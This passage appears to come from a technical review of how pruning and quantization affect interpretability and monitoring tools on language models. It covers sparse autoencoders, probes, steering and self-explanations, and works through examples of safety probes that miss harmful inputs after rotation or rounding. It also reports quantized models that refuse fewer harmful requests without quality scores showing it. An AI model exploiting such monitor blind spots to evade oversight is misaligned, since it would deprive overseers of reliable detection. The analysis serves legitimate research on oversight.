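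‖y′ − f(y′)‖ ≤ ‖y − f(y)‖ + (1 + L)‖δ‖

Squaring both sides, averaging and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E‖y′ − f(y′)‖² ≤ (√(E‖y − f(y)‖²) + (1 + L)ε)²

The SAE's root-mean-square error can therefore rise by at most (1 + L)ε. Because this is an upper limit, a high energy shows only that damage is possible.

The bound is also only a loose guide to the experiments. The main experiments used Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma models. Their activation function, JumpReLU, keeps a feature at zero until its strength passes a threshold and then jumps. A tiny shift can therefore switch a feature on or off, so no finite L exists. The SAEs also take the residual stream as their input, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. The shift there includes the effects of pruning in all earlier layers, which the energy of a single layer leaves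 out.

### What SAEBench measures

To see how old SAEs perform on pruned models, Gupte and colleagues kept the SAEs fixed and ran four groups of tests from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for comparing SAEs.

- Reconstruction tests replace the model's activations with the SAE's version and let the model continue. One result is the KL score, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. The score is 1 if the predictions don't change and 0 if they change as much as they would with all the activations set to zero.
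- The absorption test looks for general features with odd gaps. A feature for words that start with S may fail to fire on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over its role. Lower scores are better.
- The concept-removal test starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which learns to use gender as a shortcut for profession. The tester sets the ten SAE features most associated with gender to zero and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognizing profession.
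- The selectivity test sets to zero the ten features most important for one class, such as book reviews. The score is the loss of accuracy on that class minus the average loss on the others.

The concept-removal score is (A_removed − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before). *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that A_before and A_removed are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the features are removed, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. A score of 1 means that removing the features eliminated the shortcut's entire effect.

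Karvonen and colleagues designed the concept-removal and selectivity tests to work on stored activations without running the model again. The tests therefore measure whether the SAE still separates concepts, but not whether changing a feature would change what the pruned model writes. Gupte and colleagues claim too much when they treat the tests as checks that features still influence the model's behavior.

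### Old SAEs on a pruned Gemma model

The most detailed results come from Gemma-2-2B, which has an SAE for each of its 26 layers. Gupte and colleagues removed half of its weights with each method. These are the averages for the middle layers, 9 to 17:

| Version of the model | KL score | Concept removal | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.989 | 0.305 | 0.042 |
| Magnitude | 0.964 | 0.130 | 0.009 |
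| Wanda | 0.989 | 0.240 | 0.030 |
| SparseGPT | 0.987 | 0.210 | 0.026 |

After magnitude pruning, the old SAE still appears to work well by its KL score of 0.964, but the concept-removal score has fallen by 57 percent. The KL score combines the effects of all features, so it can stay high even when particular features no longer track their concepts. An auditor who checked only reconstruction would probably keep using the SAE and get much less reliable results from it.

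*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends against using the concept-removal and selectivity tests. On synthetic data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on concept removal than 11 of 35 trained ones. Still, scores on the ten-feature version of that test correlated fairly well with the SAEs' true quality (0.65), while selectivity scores had almost no correlation with it (−0.03). Repeated runs on one Gemma SAE suggest that concept-removal differences below about 0.031 could be noise. The fall from 0.305 to 0.130 is far larger and is an average over nine layers, so it is good evidence that the SAE got worse at separating concepts, though the exact size of the fall is less meaningful.

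A more serious doubt is whether the damage was hidden. Gupte and colleagues say that all three methods still leave a functional model at 50% sparsity, but they report perplexity only for Wanda (212) and SparseGPT (141). Borobia and colleagues also removed the smallest half of the weights in Gemma-2-2B and measured a perplexity of 303,290. They chose which weights to remove by comparing them across the whole model, which may have made the damage worse, and even the unpruned model had an abnormally high perplexity of 410 in their test. Still, the increase is so large that an ordinary perplexity test would probably have caught the worst case in the table.

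Lighter pruning gives better evidence of hidden damage. Duan removed the smallest 16 percent of the weights in Gemma-2-2B, which raised perplexity by about 6 percent, an increase a developer might well accept without looking further. Yet only 38.6 percent of the active features still tracked their original activity closely. These were largely the same features that survived quantization at a similar perplexity.

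### Exceptions to the ranking

Magnitude pruning is not always the most damaging method in Gupte and colleagues' tables, although they state that it is, across all eight metrics and all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. In the last eight layers, the average absorption score is 0.083 with magnitude pruning, 0.105 with Wanda and 0.121 with no pruning. Lower is better, so magnitude pruning appears to have improved the SAE. It also has the best concept-removal scores of the three methods in layers 13, 22 and 23, and scores higher than the unpruned model in layers 22 and 23.

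Magnitude pruning is clearly the most harmful method on average, but other models also show exceptions on particular layers or tests. On Mistral 7B, it scores best at preserving the model's prediction loss (0.976) and slightly exceeds SparseGPT on concept removal (0.363 against 0.362). On the tiny Pythia-70M, it has the best selectivity score.

The low absorption scores may only mean that the SAE is detecting less, since a feature that has stopped firing can't take over another feature's role. Borobia and colleagues applied an SAE trained on the original Gemma-2-2B to pruned versions of the model. Magnitude pruning to 50% sparsity reduced the number of active features per token from 89 to 58, while Wanda increased it to 112.

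The theory also fails to rank the two better methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, correctly. In the middle layers, perturbation energy was 47.1 for magnitude pruning, 21.2 for Wanda and 20.7 for SparseGPT. SparseGPT also had the lowest energy in the early and late layers, so the theory predicts that it should preserve SAEs best. But Wanda had higher average scores for explained variance and concept removal in all three groups of layers. It scored higher on concept removal in every one of the nine middle layers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perturbation energy distinguishes magnitude pruning from the other two methods, but small differences in it predict little about how well SAEs are preserved.

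### Middle layers and uneven pruning

Gupte and colleagues conclude that SAEs in the middle layers are the most vulnerable under every method. Their results for Wanda and SparseGPT on explained variance and concept removal fit this conclusion. With magnitude pruning, however, the late layers lost a larger share of their explained variance than the middle layers did (13 percent against 11) and a larger share of their selectivity score (83 percent against 79).

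The local energy doesn't explain why the middle layers are vulnerable, because it was lowest there for all three methods. Gupte and colleagues think that changes in the early layers accumulate along the residual stream. Accumulation alone should damage the late layers most, but the researchers suggest that these layers depend less on the earlier changes. They acknowledge that they have no formal explanation.

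They used this idea to prune the layers unevenly. They removed 20 percent of the weights in the first layer, increased the share steadily to 60 percent at the start of the middle layers, and kept it there through the last layer, for an average of about half. At the same average, switching from uniform pruning to this schedule lowered perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT.

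Protecting the early layers evidently helps the model predict text. Gupte and colleagues judged the schedule only by perplexity, so we don't know whether it also protects the SAEs. The schedule removes more weights from the middle layers than uniform pruning does, which could harm the SAEs that seemed most sensitive. The researchers also did not compare the schedule with OWL, an earlier method that sets each layer's sparsity by its share of unusually large activations.

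### Which features survive

An old SAE can only show whether its existing features still fire as before. Borobia and colleagues instead trained new SAEs on both the original and the pruned models and looked for matching features. They counted a feature as surviving if it and its match were each other's nearest neighbors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The table compares feature survival with the pruned model's perplexity. The unpruned perplexities were 64.2 for Gemma 3 1B, 410 for Gemma-2-2B and 17.7 for Llama 3.2 1B.

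| Model and sparsity | Features surviving: magnitude | Features surviving: Wanda | Perplexity: magnitude | Perplexity: Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 73.2% | 83.9% | 93.8 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 52.1% | 66.9% | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | 1.2% | 17.3% | over 1 million | 110,751 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 30% | 21.3% | 79.4% | 2,359 | 489 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 2,583 | 53.1 |

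Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning in every row. But on Gemma 3 at 20 and 30 percent sparsity, its perplexity was much worse, contrary to the paper's claim that Wanda consistently does better. In those cases, a developer choosing by perplexity would have picked magnitude pruning, which preserved fewer features.

The percentages are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute rates. The SAEs in each comparison apparently shared a random seed, which probably makes them more alike than independent training would.

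Borobia and colleagues were most surprised to find that rare features survived better than frequent ones. They sorted features into five groups by firing frequency. After magnitude pruning removed 30 percent of the weights in Gemma 3, 76.0 percent of the rarest group survived but only 14.6 percent of the most frequent. After Wanda removed half the weights in Llama, the figures were 91.3 and 22.9 percent. Survival fell steadily as frequency rose in 11 of 17 conditions, and the two had a strong negative correlation in four more.

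One suggestion is that pruning is more likely to disturb frequent features because they represent generic information and depend on weights that many features share. If so, an overseer looking for rare but dangerous behavior might keep the features that matter most. But rare features may instead match because both SAEs were trained from the same seed. A feature that seldom fires gets few updates during training, so in both SAEs it may stay close to the same random starting direction. Using different seeds would remove this effect, but so few features would then match that the comparison would be very hard to make.

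Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features have more effect on the model's output. They took the 100 features with the closest matches and the 100 with the worst, set each to zero in turn and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. The average effect was nearly the same for both groups, and they conclude that survival does not predict causal importance. In unpruned Gemma 3, the average was 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched, and the largest difference in any model was 1.2 percent.

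The test may not have been able to find a link. Only 64 of the 9,216 features in a Gemma 3 SAE are active on any given token, so setting one to zero should usually change nothing. An average effect of about 0.7 is implausibly large for a single feature. It may come mostly from the error the SAE adds when rebuilding the activations, which is the same whichever feature is removed. To isolate a feature's effect, a researcher should compare the model's predictions using the full SAE reconstruction with its predictions when only that feature is removed from it.

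### Good reconstruction in a broken model

Borobia and colleagues tell developers who prune with Wanda that they can keep their existing SAEs. Their main evidence is that Google's official SAE for Gemma 3 failed to reconstruct 1.1 percent of the variance in the original model's activations and 2.4 percent after Wanda removed half the weights. With magnitude pruning, the figure was 7.7 percent.

But the Wanda-pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, which means it could no longer predict text usefully. Its old SAE still reconstructed nearly 98 percent of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a model works, let alone that an SAE explains how it works.

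Explained variance gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If a few directions account for nearly all the variance, an SAE can score well by reconstructing them, even if it misses smaller signals that later layers need. Pruning with Wanda may make this more likely because it tends to keep the weights attached to large inputs.

The KL score probably has a similar weakness. It seems to compare the pruned model's predictions with the SAE to its predictions without the SAE, and not to the original model's predictions. That would explain why the Wanda-pruned Gemma-2-2B sometimes scored higher than the unpruned one. If the pruned model makes useless predictions and the SAE reproduces them, the score will still be close to 1. A developer should check that the pruned model performs well before treating either measure as evidence about its SAEs.

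### Why an earlier study found little loss

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They then compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the original models with new ones trained on the pruned models. They concluded that retraining might be unnecessary, because the old SAEs did about as well as the new ones.

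The 2025 and 2026 results don't conflict, and the choice of pruning method explains much of the contrast between them. The 2025 experiments used only Wanda, which the 2026 experiments found did much less damage than magnitude pruning. Both studies tested layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the old SAE's concept-removal score after Wanda pruning was 0.243 in 2025 and 0.218 in 2026. The 2026 score after magnitude pruning was 0.102.

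The two studies also used different baselines. In 2025, Gupte and colleagues compared the old SAE with a new SAE on the same pruned model, but not with the old SAE's performance on the original model. In the 2026 results, the old SAE's concept-removal score on the original model was 0.292. After pruning, that score was roughly 17 to 25 percent lower, even though the KL score at that layer did not fall. "Little loss" therefore describes reconstruction fairly but understates the loss in concept removal.

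The new SAE was also a poor baseline because it had about 4,659 active features per token, while the old one had 82. So many active features can help an SAE reconstruct activations well, and the new one did explain slightly more variance (0.883 against 0.867). But concepts are then likely to spread over many features, so setting ten of them to zero removes little. The new SAE's concept-removal score was 0.047. The old SAE's much better score is therefore weak evidence of how it would compare with a properly sparse new one.

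Some of the other 2025 results should also be read with caution. Gupte and colleagues treated higher absorption as better, although Karvonen and colleagues define absorption as a fault and the 2026 paper treats lower scores as better. In the tests on the MLP, the part of each layer that contains its neurons, the model's loss without any SAE should have been the same in every comparison. The 2025 paper lists it as 5.06 for the old SAE and 3.13 for the others, so those results may not come from the same model or data.

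The 2026 experiments used only old SAEs, so they can't show whether Wanda made the model itself less legible or only made the old SAEs a poor match for it. Borobia and colleagues partly answer this for Gemma-2-2B with half its weights removed. The share of variance that the old SAE failed to reconstruct rose from 0.267 on the original model to 0.373 on the pruned one, while for newly trained SAEs it fell from 0.409 to 0.379. In Llama, new SAEs did only slightly worse after Wanda pruning, with the share rising from 0.356 to 0.376. These results suggest a mismatch. But reconstruction also looked good in a broken model, so a developer who trains a new SAE should check that it still separates the concepts that overseers need to monitor.

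## Quantization: the same model at lower numerical precision

Quantization keeps all of a model's weights but stores each with fewer bits. The two billion weights in the layers of Gemma-2-2B take up about 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 1 gigabyte at 4 bits. Many people run open models in this form, while researchers usually build their probes and SAEs on the full-precision original. At 8 bits, most of these tools seem to keep working. At 4 bits, results range from the loss of most SAE features to no significant loss in steering (changing a model's behavior by editing its activations). Much depends on how crudely the developer rounds the weights and how strong a signal the tool relies on.

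### Rounding to the nearest step

In round-to-nearest quantization, the developer chooses a step size s for a group of weights, divides each weight by s and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The model stores the whole numbers and s, and multiplies each whole number by s to approximate the original weight. With b bits, the largest whole number is q = 2^(b−1) − 1, which is 127 at 8 bits and 7 at 4 bits. Developers often set s to the group's largest absolute weight divided by q, so that this weight maps to q or −q.

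For example, a group might contain the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.12 and 0.04.

| Precision | Step size | Weights after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.70 / 127 ≈ 0.0055 | 0.700, −0.320, 0.121, 0.039 |
| 4 bits | 0.70 / 7 = 0.10 | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 |

At 4 bits the smallest weight becomes zero, as it would under magnitude pruning. If the largest weight were 7.0 instead of 0.70, the 4-bit step would be 1 and the other three weights would become zero. One unusually large value can therefore greatly reduce the precision of the other weights in its group.

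Removing a bit roughly doubles the step, so the squared error should grow about fourfold. Duan found this pattern in Gemma-2-2B, where the mean squared error of the weights was about 300 times larger at 4 bits than at 8.

Rounding a finished model takes little computing. Quantization-aware training takes more, because the developer trains the model while it computes with rounded weights, so that it can learn to make up for the errors. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a Google model that turns text, images and audio into vectors. Its 4-bit versions were trained this way, and the paper reports that their quality is comparable to the unrounded model's. Their features may still differ from the unrounded model's, because the further training could move the model to a new internal arrangement that tolerates rounding better.

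### Feature survival from 8 bits to 4

Duan's 7-bit result for Gemma-2-2B belongs to a larger experiment that also covered other bit-widths and the much smaller Pythia-70M. For Gemma, the frozen SAE read layer 12 over 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activity in the two models:

c = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²)

Here xₜ is the feature's activity on token t in the original model, yₜ is its activity on that token in the rounded model, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A feature counted as surviving if c was above 0.9. The percentages cover only features that fired on more than 0.1 percent of tokens in the original model.

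| Bits | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: mean correlation | Gemma: perplexity change | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: perplexity change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.966 | +2.6% | 98.3% | +1.0% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 0.943 | −5.6% | 86.3% | +2.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 0.891 | +4.0% | 62.4% | +14.7% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 0.764 | +17.7% | 38.0% | +71.2% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 0.494 | +46.1% | 14.5% | +371% |

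Most of the features that failed were degraded but not lost. Above 5 bits, no Gemma feature had a correlation below 0.5. At 5 bits, 5.9 percent did, and at 4 bits, more than half did. Comparing the original model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature, so the measuring procedure did not create the differences.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the threshold. At 6 bits, the median correlation in Gemma was 0.903, so most features would have counted as lost under a slightly stricter threshold. In Pythia at 6 bits, 80 percent of features survived with a threshold of 0.8 and 44 percent with 0.95.

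Correlation also doesn't detect a uniform change in scale. If rounding halved a feature's activity on every token, the correlation would still be 1, but an alarm set to go off at a fixed activity level might no longer go off.

The layer matters even more than the threshold. At 6 bits, 99.95 percent of features survived in Pythia's layer 2, but only 62.4 percent survived in layer 4, probably because errors from earlier layers accumulate. Duan concludes that the pattern is not specific to one layer, and survival did decline with fewer bits in both, but a developer would have had almost no reason to worry about layer 2. The Gemma figures come from only one of its 26 layers, so we can't use them to estimate how much of the whole model a given bit-width damages.

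### Which features fail first

A simple model of noise accounts for much of this pattern. Suppose rounding adds random noise to a feature's activity, and let r be the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the feature's original activity. If the noise is independent of the activity, then

c = 1 / √(1 + r²)

The correlation falls below 0.9 once r exceeds about 0.48. A feature with r = 0.25 at 7 bits would have a correlation of 0.97. If the noise doubles with each bit removed, its correlation would be 0.89 at 6 bits, 0.71 at 5 and 0.45 at 4. These values are fairly close to the averages for Gemma, although the calculation does not account for an SAE setting weak features to zero.

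If this model is roughly right, features with strong activity should survive best, and they did. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92 percent of the quarter of features with the highest peak activity in the original model survived, compared with 5 percent of the quarter with the lowest. Duan also fitted a classifier to predict survival from four statistics of each feature (its rarity, its average activity, its peak activity, and the ratio of peak to average). Given a surviving and a failing feature picked at random, the classifier scored the survivor higher 97 percent of the time in Gemma and 92 percent in Pythia. Before rounding a model, a developer could use such statistics to decide which features to recheck, but Duan fitted the classifier separately for each model and did not test whether it works on a new one.

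Rarely firing features survived better than frequent ones, as Borobia and colleagues found for pruning. A shared random seed might explain the pruning result but can't explain this one, because Duan used a single frozen SAE. This makes it more likely that rare features really are more robust. However, the cutoff of 0.1 percent excluded 9,240 of the SAE's 16,384 features, so we don't know whether the rarest features survive, and the excluded ones could easily include a feature for a rare, dangerous behavior.

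Duan also compared 6-bit rounding with magnitude pruning at a similar perplexity, using Jaccard overlap, the number of features that failed under both methods divided by the number that failed under either. The overlap was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma, compared with about 0.24 and 0.37 if the failures were unrelated. In Gemma, pruning damaged more features than rounding did (61.4 percent against 48.7 percent), so 0.79 is almost the highest overlap possible, and practically every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning.

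The ranking of features by damage was also nearly identical, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Weak features seem vulnerable to any disturbance of the weights, so a developer who knows which features pruning damages can probably guess which ones rounding will damage.

### Did perplexity really improve at 7 bits?

The 5.6 percent improvement in perplexity is the weakest part of the result. Duan measured a perplexity of 458 for the unrounded Gemma-2-2B on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. The figure is this high partly because the test cut the text into blocks of 256 tokens, so the model kept losing its context. A second test with overlapping windows of 2,048 tokens gave 46. But *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports 8.73 for the same model and dataset, also with a 2,048-token context.

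The gap between 46 and 8.73 means that, on average (a geometric mean), the model in Duan's better test gave the correct token less than a fifth of the probability that it gave in the other study. Sathyanarayanan and Xu began every window with a special beginning-of-text marker. Leaving out this marker might explain Duan's figures, but that is only a guess. Duan warns that the 46 is not comparable with benchmark results.

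The improvement at 7 bits appeared in both tests and in five random samples of text, where it ranged from 6.3 to 6.7 percent. But a model that is predicting text this badly might benefit from a disturbance that would harm it in normal use, so the results are not good evidence that rounding to 7 bits improves Gemma. At 6 bits, perplexity was 4.0 percent worse in one test and 3.5 percent better in the other.

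The survival percentages don't use perplexity, but they come from the same run that gave the perplexity of 458. The activations may be abnormal too, so someone should repeat the measurement with the model working properly. The Pythia results support a more modest version of the claim, that a small change in perplexity can accompany a noticeable change in features, even if the apparent improvement in Gemma turns out to be an artifact. At 7 bits, Pythia's perplexity rose by only 2.3 percent while 13.7 percent of its features fell below the threshold, and its baseline perplexity of 67.8 is more believable for such a small model.

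Better evidence also suggests that perplexity understates what quantization removes. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations of four models to 4 bits, using the settings that gave each model its best perplexity. Perplexity rose by 6 to 16 percent, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10 to 23 percent. Each model lost 43 to 51 percent of the answers that only it knew, while three of the four lost only 6 to 9 percent of the answers that all four knew. Perplexity still ranked the settings correctly in 33 of 34 comparisons, so it is useful for choosing between quantizers but not for judging how much damage they do.

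Rare facts were thus lost first, although rare features survived best in Duan's experiment. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a feature that seldom fires can still fire strongly, whereas a fact that seldom appeared in training is probably stored only weakly.

### Damage that the rest of the model hides

Output scores can stay steady partly because other parts of a model make up for damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied this in attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. In their task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name Mary rather than John. In Pythia-410M, they identified the heads that retrieve the right name and rounded the weights of ten of them to 4 bits. This reduced those heads' direct contribution to the right name's lead over the wrong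 one by 1.70 logits (a logit is a model's raw score for a token). The lead in the final output fell by only 0.54 logits because other components adjusted.

The researchers deliberately used a poor rounding method, so the size of the damage isn't typical. But the experiment shows that an output test can miss most of the damage to a component that interpretability researchers have identified.

Larger models compensated less. When Gupta and colleagues removed enough heads to take away 0.5 logits of direct contribution, Pythia-410M made up for all of it, while in Pythia-12B about 0.38 logits of the reduction reached the output. They saw a similar trend when they quantized the heads. If this holds for other tasks, ordinary tests may miss more of the damage in the small models researchers usually study than in large ones.

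### Simple rounding and deployed quantizers

Round-to-nearest is cruder than most methods developers use, especially at 4 bits. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ones, GPTQ and AWQ. GPTQ uses second-order information about how errors in different weights affect a layer's output, much as SparseGPT does in pruning. AWQ accounts for unusually large activations, somewhat as Wanda does. The NF4 format, also common, replaces evenly spaced steps with 16 levels suited to the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights.

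In the pruning experiments, methods that used activations usually did much less damage to SAEs than methods that used only the weights. The same may well be true of quantization. Duan tested only simple rounding with one step size for each output of a weight matrix, so a carefully quantized model would probably have a higher survival rate at 4 bits than the reported 12.4 percent.

But better quantizers can also leave problems that quality scores miss. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 11 models quantized to 4 bits with GPTQ or AWQ. In seven of them, quality held steady or improved while the model refused substantially fewer requests in safety tests. Across all the quantized models with this pattern, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

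### Rotation: a pure case of tool mismatch

Developers who also round activations must deal with outliers, a few values that are much larger than the rest. Rotation-based methods spread these values out before rounding. QuaRot (Ashkboos et al., 2024) uses random rotations built from matrices of equal-sized positive and negative entries, while SpinQuant learns its rotations.

A rotation matrix R changes the direction of a vector but not its length, and its inverse is Rᵀ. Rotation is a special case of the matrix change that Elhage and colleagues described for word embeddings. If the activations x become Rx and the next weight matrix W becomes WRᵀ, the output stays the same in exact arithmetic.

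Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is often large and has nothing to do with harm. The second is small and signals harmful intent, so a probe raises an alarm when this activation exceeds 0.2. The developer rotates the activations by 45 degrees, which turns (x₁, x₂) into ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₂ − x₁)/√2). If nobody adjusts the probe, it still reads the second number.

| Original activations | Probe before rotation | Old probe after rotation | Rotated probe after rotation |
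|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 0.4), harmful | 0.40, alarm | −4.67, no alarm | 0.40, alarm |
| (7, 0), harmless | 0, no alarm | −4.95, no alarm | 0, no alarm |
| (−7, 0), harmless | 0, no alarm | 4.95, false alarm | 0, no alarm |

The old probe now responds mostly to the unrelated activation, so it misses the harmful input and raises a false alarm on a harmless one. The developer fixes this by replacing the probe's weights w with Rw, which restores every original score, as in the earlier matrix example. For an SAE, the developer similarly replaces the encoder E with ERᵀ and the decoder D with RD. This is purely tool mismatch, because the model has lost no information and is no harder to interpret.

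Rounding can destroy information, and rotating the activations first helps prevent this. If the developer rounds (7, 0.4) to 4 bits without rotating it, the step is 1 and the result is (7, 0), so no probe could recover the harm signal from the rounded activations. Rotating first gives (5.23, −4.67), which rounds to (5.23, −4.49). The rotated probe's output is then 0.53 instead of 0.4, which is still enough to flag the harm.

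Real models show the same effect on a larger scale. Sathyanarayanan and Xu looked at the inputs to the last weight matrix in each layer's MLP, where outliers were worst. Without rotation, 93 to 98 percent of values rounded to zero at 4 bits, which removed 19 to 31 percent of the activations' squared length. After a full rotation, 19 to 22 percent of values rounded to zero, which removed only 0.5 percent of the squared length.

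Whether an old probe fails depends on where the developer applies the rotation. If the software rotates activations just before rounding and rotates them back afterward, activations elsewhere in the model keep their original coordinates, so probes there still work. If the developer builds the rotation into the stored weights, the activations that pass between layers may stay rotated. An overseer who has the matrix R can then convert every probe exactly, but someone who downloads the model without R would have to fit new ones.

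### Probes and steering on quantized models

Methods that rely on one broad direction seem to survive quantization better than the average SAE feature does. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) studied directions for positive sentiment and for long reasoning in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed each direction separately at each precision by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for its opposite. The cosine similarity to the full-precision direction was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 in the 4-bit NF4 format. These are very close matches, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity near zero.

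Steering for sentiment still worked on the quantized models. Steering reduced mathematical ability about as much at 8 bits as at full precision, while the comparison at 4 bits was inconclusive. Quantization alone sometimes did more harm than steering. Mistral's score on a school mathematics test fell from 54.5 to 36.5 percent when the model was quantized to NF4, a 4-bit format, without steering.

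Bhandari and Wade found new directions for each quantized model, so they did not test whether an old one would still work. Makarov (2026) tested this in *One Vector or Many?* by steering Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B to write less toxic text. For three of the four steering methods, moving the method from the full-precision model to its NF4 version, instead of refitting it there, caused no significant increase in toxicity. For the most effective method, the 95 percent confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than 14 percent of the toxicity that remained after ordinary steering. The fourth method did worse when refitted, probably because its results vary considerably from one fit to the next.

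This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the old directions still influence what the quantized model writes. It also contrasts sharply with the finding that 12.4 percent of features survived 4-bit rounding in the same Gemma model. One possible reason is that NF4 is a better quantizer than simple rounding. Another is that the difference between toxic and ordinary text is probably a stronger signal than most single features. These two studies don't show which reason matters more.

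Linear probes may be robust to quantization because little of the rounding error falls along the direction a probe reads. A probe's score changes only when the activations move along that direction, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, a random shift typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, since √4,096 = 64. A shift 10 percent as long as the activation vector would therefore move it by only about 0.16 percent of the vector's length along the probe's direction. This is negligible for a strong signal but could obscure a weak SAE feature. Rounding errors aren't completely random, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

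Direct tests of internal safety signals are broadly consistent with this. *Silent Alarm* (2026) measured how well models' internal signals separated dangerous prompts from harmless ones, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Rounding to 8 bits changed AUC by less than 0.011 in every model. The effect of rounding to 4 bits varied. AUC fell in one small Qwen model but barely changed in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) fitted probes to models that were already quantized and got an AUC of 0.904 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA, a difficult test of truthfulness. New probes can therefore work well on quantized models, although these scores don't show how much better probes would do on the original models.

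Average accuracy can hide changes in a probe's individual decisions. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, moved probes between 32-bit and 16-bit number formats, a much milder change than quantization to 8 or 4 bits. When the probes read the end of a prompt, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points and only 0.076 percent of decisions changed. Once the models began generating text, rounding differences sometimes changed their word choices. Where the text had diverged, 12.9 percent of decisions changed, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 percent where it hadn't. Researchers comparing a probe on an original and a quantized model should therefore give both the same text, as Duan did with the SAE, or differences in wording could look like damage to the probe.

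A working probe also doesn't guarantee that a model is safe. Kadadekar tried to use internal measurements, including the direction associated with refusal, to identify quantized models that had stopped refusing, but the measurements distinguished these models from the others poorly or not at all. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this difference was not specific to the models that had become dangerous.

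### Neuron counts and self-explanations

Coarser measurements of a model's internals change little after quantization. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared several models at 16, 8 and 4 bits. Calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, usually changed little and sometimes improved. The share of dead neurons, which stay at or near zero on every input, also hardly changed. In the first layer of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, it was 21.5 percent at all three precisions.

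These results are compatible with Duan's, because a neuron can stay active while responding to different things. Singh and Sajjad also counted the neurons in three layers of each model that contributed most to answers on a reading test. This count did change in some models, falling from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits in Mistral-7B and rising from 4,693 to 4,942 in Qwen-3B. The counts don't show whether the same neurons were involved, or whether people would find them harder to understand.

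Models' written explanations also held up fairly well under quantization. Wang and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using GPTQ, AWQ and simpler integer formats. They asked the models to explain their answers in words, and to edit an input just enough to change their own prediction. Some of the tests checked whether explanations were faithful, meaning that they reflected what had determined the answer. For example, the researchers planted a hint that pushed the model toward a particular answer and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. Average faithfulness fell by at most 3.9 percent, and larger models lost less. Explanation quality fell by at most 4.4 percent, and quantized models sometimes did better than the originals.

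People noticed more of a difference. In a study with 48 participants, their ratings of the explanations' trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5 percent. A language model that rated the same explanations didn't reliably agree with the participants, so a developer who relied on automatic ratings could miss the decline.

The models produced the verbal explanations when asked to think step by step before answering, so the results are also relevant to monitoring chains of thought. But these were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, which don't produce the long reasoning that more recent models do. We can't use a small loss of faithfulness in a short explanation to estimate how often a monitor would miss a harmful plan in a long one.

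### Explanations that depend on architecture

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that a model's design can matter more than the number of bits. *Same Predictions, Different Reasons* (Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman, 2026) quantized five classifiers to 8 and 4 bits and used two tools to map which parts of an image influenced each prediction. One, LIME, makes many altered copies of an image and checks how the prediction changes. The table gives the average correlation between LIME's maps for the original and quantized models.

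| Classifier | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

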